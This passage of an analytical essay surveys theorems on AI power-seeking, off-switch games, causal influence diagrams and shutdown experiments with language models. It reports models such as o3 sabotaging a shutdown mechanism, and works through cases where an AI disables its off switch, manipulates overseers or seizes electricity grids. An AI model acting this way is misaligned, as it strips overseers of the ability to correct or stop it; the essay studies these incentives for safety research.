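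What Tarsney can prove depends on what "larger" means:

| How situation A's lotteries compare with B's | A random agent's choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| A has all of B's lotteries and more | more likely to be A |
| A has all of B's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | certain to be A |
| A has a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and more | at least as likely to be A |
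| A has a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | more likely to be A |

The third row resembles Turner and colleagues' condition that one set of options contains a copy of another. Tarsney gives an example in which the extra option brings no advantage. Going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y in the upper lottery gives the first of the lower two, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and one more option. But compared with going up, both lower lotteries only move probability from X to Y. The agent therefore goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, and the two preferences are equally likely.

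Tarsney's argument for survival uses the first row. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so the living agent has the dead one's lottery and others. He acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised. For instance, if operators would replace a switched-off machine with a better one, the old machine couldn't bring about the same result by standing idle. Adding such a replacement policy would invalidate the comparison without removing anything the machine can do while it is on.

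A similar argument implies that free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But Gallow describes an agent that pays to stay ignorant. A predictor that never errs has given the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction pays the 90 and ends up with 9. If it learned the prediction, it would gain nothing by handing one back, so it would refuse, and the predictor would have given it nothing. A resolute agent refuses to pay the 90, hands back one paperclip anyway and ends up with 99. Tarsney's argument doesn't cover this case because the chance events in his trees don't depend on predictions of the agent's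 plan.

### Why some options have no ranking

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict how random agents choose (Proposition 5). For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

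An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1. Raising the probability of a good outcome would give it only 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, because that gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. If "more power" is meant to predict which option agents choose, we can't say which option gives more power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

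Power-seeking is easier to predict if the agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would refuse this if it had to give up nothing to get it. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot to seek power. His results are less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can get close to absolute power.

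How much risk an agent would accept still depends on its goals. Suppose each of the ten outcomes is equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can try to seize absolute power, but if it fails, it gets its worst outcome.

| The agent's utilities | Value of doing nothing | Highest chance of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome at 0, nine at 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
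| One outcome at 1, nine at 0 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an engineer improved a system's security so that attempts failed 60% of the time instead of 40%, the change would deter the agent with evenly spaced utilities. The easily pleased agent would not try at either failure rate, and the hard-to-please agent would try at both.

### A human at the off switch

In these models, the off switch isn't controlled by an operator who has their own knowledge. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add such an operator in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot wants to maximise what a human values but is unsure what that is. The human can switch the robot off, and the robot can disable the switch.

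*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, it expects 7 − 6 = 1. If it defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot expects 7. It defers because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks.

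If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e. This is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human errors it will tolerate:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
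| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general result that fits this pattern. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the 95% row shows for a human who errs one time in ten.

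A robot can therefore stop deferring after a change that affects neither its goal nor the number of outcomes. For example, a robot might learn its first owner's preferences until it is 95% confident about an action. It defers to that owner, who errs in only 5% of decisions. If a new owner has the same preferences but errs in 10% of decisions, the same robot acts without asking.

Another source of information can have a similar effect. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot that can learn what it needs elsewhere may disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the example, a robot that is 70% confident expects a payoff of 5.7 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. If it could disable the switch and consult a survey that is wrong 2% of the time, it would expect 6.74.

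A robot can also have an incentive to bypass the off switch when it knows more than the human. Suppose the robot has discovered that an action is worth 10, but the human still gives it only a 60% chance of being good. The human expects 6 − 8 = −2 and would switch the robot off. The robot then gets 10 by acting and 0 by deferring, even though both want the same thing and the human is rational given what they know. If the robot can show the human its evidence, the incentive to bypass the switch disappears.

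The robot's request might also lead the human to infer that the action is good, since a reliable robot would have switched itself off if it had found the action to be bad. But if more than three quarters of robots like this one were faulty and asked regardless of what they knew, the request would be too weak as evidence that the action is good, and the human should still press the switch.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

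Tom Everitt and colleagues represent such situations with *causal influence diagrams*. These have nodes for an agent's decisions, for events in the world and for what the agent values, with arrows showing what can influence what. As Clark states their criterion, a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to something the agent values.

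A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows contains it, even if others don't. For example, a robot's report might influence whether a human presses the off switch, which in turn affects the robot's reward. An honest report leads to a press 30% of the time and a misleading one 10% of the time. The robot gets 10 if it stays on. The diagram is the same whatever the robot gets for being switched off, but the incentive changes. If that reward is 0, misleading the human raises the robot's expected reward by 2. If it is 10, misleading the human makes no difference, and if it is 12, misleading the human lowers the expected reward by 0.4.

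A diagram is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out. If an engineer cuts every path from the robot's decision through the off switch to its reward, the robot has no incentive to control the switch, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If a path remains, whether the incentive exists depends on those values.

Clark adds that the criterion doesn't distinguish between earning trust and manipulating people. A robot can make its overseers less likely to intervene by behaving well and letting them see it, or by falsifying what they see. Both methods work by affecting what the overseers observe. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the robot would still gain by changing the observations if its conduct stayed the same.

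### Does a human veto lower the value of every goal?

Clark argues that human power to override an agent is an obstacle to almost any goal the agent could have. The argument applies to agents with a *settled* goal, meaning that they don't expect human intervention to correct the goal or their mistakes in pursuing it. For the argument to apply, the goal must also take time and require the agent to keep operating, and it must not inherently require human welfare.

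Suppose such an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervened, and an intervention would reduce that by 60 on average. The agent expects 97 units if the chance of intervention is 5%, and 94 if it is 10%. It therefore does better when humans are less inclined to intervene, as long as their ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the average severity of an intervention stay the same.

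Clark presents this as an answer to Gallow. The derivation works for one goal at a time, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over goals. It holds for every goal that meets its conditions, but one of those conditions is that intervention causes an expected loss. Under that condition, it is unsurprising that more frequent intervention causes a larger loss. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost entirely from the definitions.

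Clark's argument derives the incentive without a distribution over goals, but it needs one to predict how common the incentive will be, because only some agents meet its conditions. In the hub example with three outcomes and independent rewards, being switched off is a loss for only 3/4 of far-sighted agents, the same share as before. The conditions exclude Thorstad's agent, which values the off state at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. They also exclude an agent whose task continues without it, such as one that only has to start an irreversible process. For a particular agent, direct evidence about its goal could replace the distribution.

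An agent's incentive to avoid intervention also depends on the mistakes it expects to make. If interventions catch enough mistakes to raise its achievement by 10 on average, increasing the probability of intervention from 5% to 10% raises its expected total from 100.5 to 101. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover such agents, or those in the off-switch game that learn about their objective from human decisions. He conjectures that agents usually have settled goals.

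Clark's more distinctive claim is that an agent that values human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity but may still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. Clark assumes about 20,000 such overseers in a population of 8.1 billion. If welfare is a simple sum and the manipulation harms only the overseers, even the loss of all their welfare would reduce the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. Spreading the power to override over more people would weaken this incentive, as would a goal that counted manipulation as a harm to everyone governed or prohibited it outright.

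### Useful power and catastrophic power

Agents don't pursue everything that would serve their goals, as in the earlier example of robbing a bank. Thorstad therefore separates three claims:

- **Goal realisation.** Power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

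Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs the claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this about far-sighted optimal agents. An agent may avoid shutdown in order to save whales, and power in the theorem's sense just means being in a good position to save them.

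One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each give way if anyone asked for something else. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Gallow adds that eliminating humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, because people's decisions tend to create new choices for it.

Whether a power-seeking agent seeks power catastrophically can depend on how well others defend themselves. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of something it values. Asking for more electricity would add 5 units but lose 1 to the time spent asking, so the agent asks and ends up with 104. Seizing the world's electricity grids for good would raise its output to 108, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. With an 80% chance of success, the attempt yields 86.4 units on average, so asking is better.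 Seizing the grids becomes better once the chance exceeds about 96%, and at 99% it yields 106.9 on average. The agent would still refrain at 99% if it subtracted 3 units for the harm to everyone else.

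## Do simulated agents and language models respond to these changes as the theorems suggest?

The environments discussed so far have been small enough to solve by hand. Researchers have also computed POWER in larger simulated environments, and others have observed what language models do when they learn that a shutdown is coming. Computing POWER shows what the definition implies for a particular map, but we can learn whether trained systems respond to the number of options they have only by observing their behaviour.

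### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER in a maze of 31 cells, where an agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The maze has no off state, so the results concern where an agent would want to be, not whether it would want to avoid being shut down.

For an agent with γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions. When γ is close to 0, POWER is the expected reward of the best cell the agent can occupy on the next step, which is n/(n + 1) with n cells to choose from: 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three passages meet. A far-sighted agent can reach any cell eventually, so its POWER depends on how long the journeys take, and at γ = 0.99 POWER is highest near the centre of the maze. The differences at this discount rate are small, however, and Turner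 and colleagues' bound for reversible moves limits the gap between neighbouring cells to 0.01.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze: H, which represents a human, and A, which represents a powerful AI. H learns the best policy for each of many reward functions before A has learned anything. H's policies then stay fixed while A learns its best response to each. The agents' rewards are independent, yet H has less POWER when A has more choices. With H in the same cell and γ = 0.1, H's POWER is 0.680 when A stands in a corridor and 0.653 when A stands at a junction. Over all 961 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.54.

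Next they changed the transitions by forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can overlap | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

This change to the environment eases the conflict between short-sighted agents but worsens it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lose a move when they stand side by side, so they share an interest in keeping apart. When the agents are far-sighted, A has the most POWER where it is close to trapping H in a dead-end corridor, and H has little POWER there. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they didn't publish the figures for other discount rates.

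The correlations also depend on what counts as one state. Each agent gets a separate reward for every *pair* of positions, so its reward depends on where the other agent stands. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, agents that could overlap would have no effect on each other, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would be exactly 0. The conflict in the left-hand column therefore comes from assigning rewards to pairs of positions. Blocking a corridor physically restricts movement, so it would matter under either kind of reward.

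These calculations extend the definition of POWER to new maps, but they can't show that a trained system seeks it. They are more useful for preparing a test of whether one does. Gladstone AI, the company where Harris did this work, has released the code as POWERplay, which estimates the POWER of states in MDPs, including some with two agents.

### Telling a language model that it will be shut down

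In the best-known behavioural experiments, run by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, a language model works through a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it receives a message that requesting the next problem will shut it down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* varies the instructions in a similar environment. A model counts as complying only if it requests the next problem immediately after the warning. Each figure below comes from 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

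| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

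OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode of the last three versions, with 500 episodes each. The 7% in the top row is low partly because the strict measure counts trying to submit answers early or save work as non-compliance. The model often did this rather than fight shutdown.

In the first three versions, the model has the same options before and after shutdown. If its choice depended only on those options, the compliance rate would not have changed. But the new wording also changed the task, and the theorems allow for agents that value shutdown above finishing the problems. The result is evidence against a drive to keep options open that is strong enough to override instructions. It would be evidence against a weaker drive only if the model's goal and its understanding of the task had stayed the same.

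Gemini's interpretation of the task probably varied too. Among the episodes in which it failed to comply, 33% in the first version and 89% in the second included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats this message as a puzzle isn't choosing between survival and shutdown as the experimenters defined them.

The threat of replacement is closer to a change that matters in the formal models, because it makes shutdown more clearly permanent. That should give an agent with plans beyond the maths problems more incentive to resist. However, Google DeepMind added the threat only to the instructions that already produced 100% compliance, and those instructions may have been strong enough to hide any effect. Adding the threat to the second version, where 16% of episodes were already non-compliant, would have been more informative.

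The last version changes what an agent loses by shutting down. Once the answers are submitted, an agent that cares only about the maths problems has no reason to stay on, though most agents with randomly drawn goals would still have one. Full compliance therefore fits an agent that resisted shutdown to finish its task better than one with a strong general preference for staying on. It doesn't rule out a mild preference, because even with no failures to comply in 1,000 independent episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

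Palisade ran its own follow-up and found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found that it worked less well than their own. Because instructions with much the same purpose gave different results, a modest effect of the available options would be hard to detect in this setting.

### Does resistance for the sake of a task count?

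Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about whether instruction-following explains the behaviour away. One argued that an AI which avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the logic of instrumental convergence, even if it cares more about explicit instructions. It needn't carry a survival drive between conversations, because even if it received a different goal each time, it could work out again that staying on was useful.

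That is close to what the theorems claim, since they count goals and don't require any one agent to have a lasting drive. Another participant replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, its users can add that shutdown always takes priority. This is harder if training has given the model an unbounded goal of its own. The other side doubted that anyone could list every useful but unwanted action in advance.

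I think both sides are right, but about different predictions. The convergence argument implies that new tasks will create new reasons to resist, but not that a model will act on those reasons when its instructions forbid it. One commenter proposed replacing the maths task with a goal instilled by further training, so that the conflict wouldn't come from the instructions. A participant defending the study expected more resistance in that case. If that is right, changing the source of a model's goal would affect its resistance even if its options stayed the same.

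### Steering a model towards or away from power

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave models opposite instructions and tested them on 76 written scenarios about matters such as shutdown, self-replication and avoiding monitoring. The experiment used two sizes and three variants of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Base models have only their initial training, Instruct models are further trained to follow instructions, and Thinking models are trained to reason at greater length.

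Each scenario ended with one of two short additions. One encouraged the model to keep its ability to act and to finish its objective without interruption, while the other, among other things, required openness and forbade resisting shutdown. Another language model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-seeking strategy.

| Model | Encouraged | Forbidden | Difference (points) |
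|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

The additions are instructions about which options to value, and they leave the options in each scenario unchanged. One of them is close to a request for the behaviour that the judge looks for, so the high rates don't show that models seek power as a means to some other goal. Because there was no neutral version, we also can't tell how much of each difference comes from encouragement and how much from prohibition.

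The results are relevant to retargetability, the condition that Turner and Tadepalli use in place of optimality, because models with further training are much easier to move from one kind of answer to the other than base models are. But the theorem requires that for each setting that doesn't favour power, several rearrangements of it do. Two instructions written to have opposite effects can't establish this.

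The figures also don't show a clear effect of competence. From the smaller to the larger model, the difference grows for Instruct and shrinks for Base and Thinking. With prohibition, the larger Instruct model appears slightly safer, at 2.8% against 4.2%, but those percentages suggest only two answers out of 71 against three. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

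### Why these prompts seldom meet the theorems' conditions

An experiment can test whether a system meets a theorem's premises, or behaves as if it did, but it can't refute the theorem itself, which has a proof. Prompts make such tests difficult in several ways.

The theorems concern how many goals lead to power-seeking, but these experiments mostly repeat the same task. A thousand episodes with the same instructions give a good estimate of how one model pursues that task, but don't show how it would behave across a thousand different ones.

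A prompt also doesn't list the possible states. The experimenters treat the simulated computer as either running or off, but the outcomes that affect the model's choices might be a solved problem, a satisfied user or a passed test. If every possible sequence of words counted as a separate outcome, and the text could continue after the "shutdown", being off might leave as many possible outcomes as staying on. The horizon is just as unclear, since a prompt doesn't set a discount rate and what happens after the model's answer may not affect its choices.

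If a model accepts shutdown in one setting, that is only weak evidence about whether it has a drive to keep its options open. It may have no reason to stay on, follow a learned rule to obey, not believe the shutdown threat, or lack the skill to resist. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack the drive, and that under clear instructions it complies throughout the experiment with probability 0.9 if it has the drive and 0.99 if it doesn't. Full compliance then lowers the probability of the drive only from 50% to about 48%. More episodes add little evidence if the instructions suppress the drive in all of them.

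Resistance to shutdown is ambiguous too, because a model without any general drive may resist in order to finish its task. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the broader claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. He considers the existing experiments weak support for the broader claim, and suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

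### An experiment that changes only the options

A direct test would keep the goal and the wording fixed and change only which outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent in a game can either switch off or enter a hub. Its instructions list a score for every ending, and a map shows which doors are open. Being off scores 5, one ending behind the hub also scores 5, and all the others score 0. The experimenters use the same list in every version and change only which doors are locked.

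| Endings that the experimenters unlock | Agent that cares only about the score | Agent that likes having options | Agent that wants to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the extra ones | no preference | no preference | stays on |
| Eight worth 0 behind the hub | no preference | stays on | stays on |
| Eight worth 0 behind the off switch | no preference | switches off | stays on |

An agent that understands the scores gains nothing from the extra endings, so if they change its choice, it is responding to the number of options itself. The experimenters could then raise the score of the choice it rejected until it switched, which would show how many points it gives up to keep the extra options. The third row separates a preference for options from a preference for survival, which the usual shutdown experiments can't do.

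To make the results easier to interpret, the experimenters could call the off state "the blue room" in some runs and not mention shutdown, which would measure the effect of the word. They could also shuffle a set of different scores among the endings. An agent that plans well and cares only about the score should then stay on in about 3/4 of the shufflings when there are three endings behind the hub, and in about 9/10 when there are nine. If an agent can't do this, we can infer little about its motives from its other choices. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often agents stay on, the experimenters would need about 390 independent choices in each version, preferably with many different maps.

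Because this game supplies the scores, it leaves out the values that a trained agent brings to unfamiliar outcomes. To include them, experimenters could train many small agents with different reward functions in one building, then move them without further training to new buildings with an off switch. Half the agents would go to a building with three rooms and half to one with nine. If their values for the new states were effectively random draws from the goals compatible with training, as *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes, fewer agents should shut down in the larger building. For far-sighted agents that collect the off state's reward at every step, the share that switch off should be about 25% with three rooms and 10% with nine. About 100 agents in each building would usually be enough to detect that difference.

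If the agents had instead learned to value particular features, such as parcels, adding rooms without parcels should not change how often shutdown occurs. The experimenters could test this by putting parcels in the six additional rooms and checking whether shutdown became rarer only when the parcels were there.
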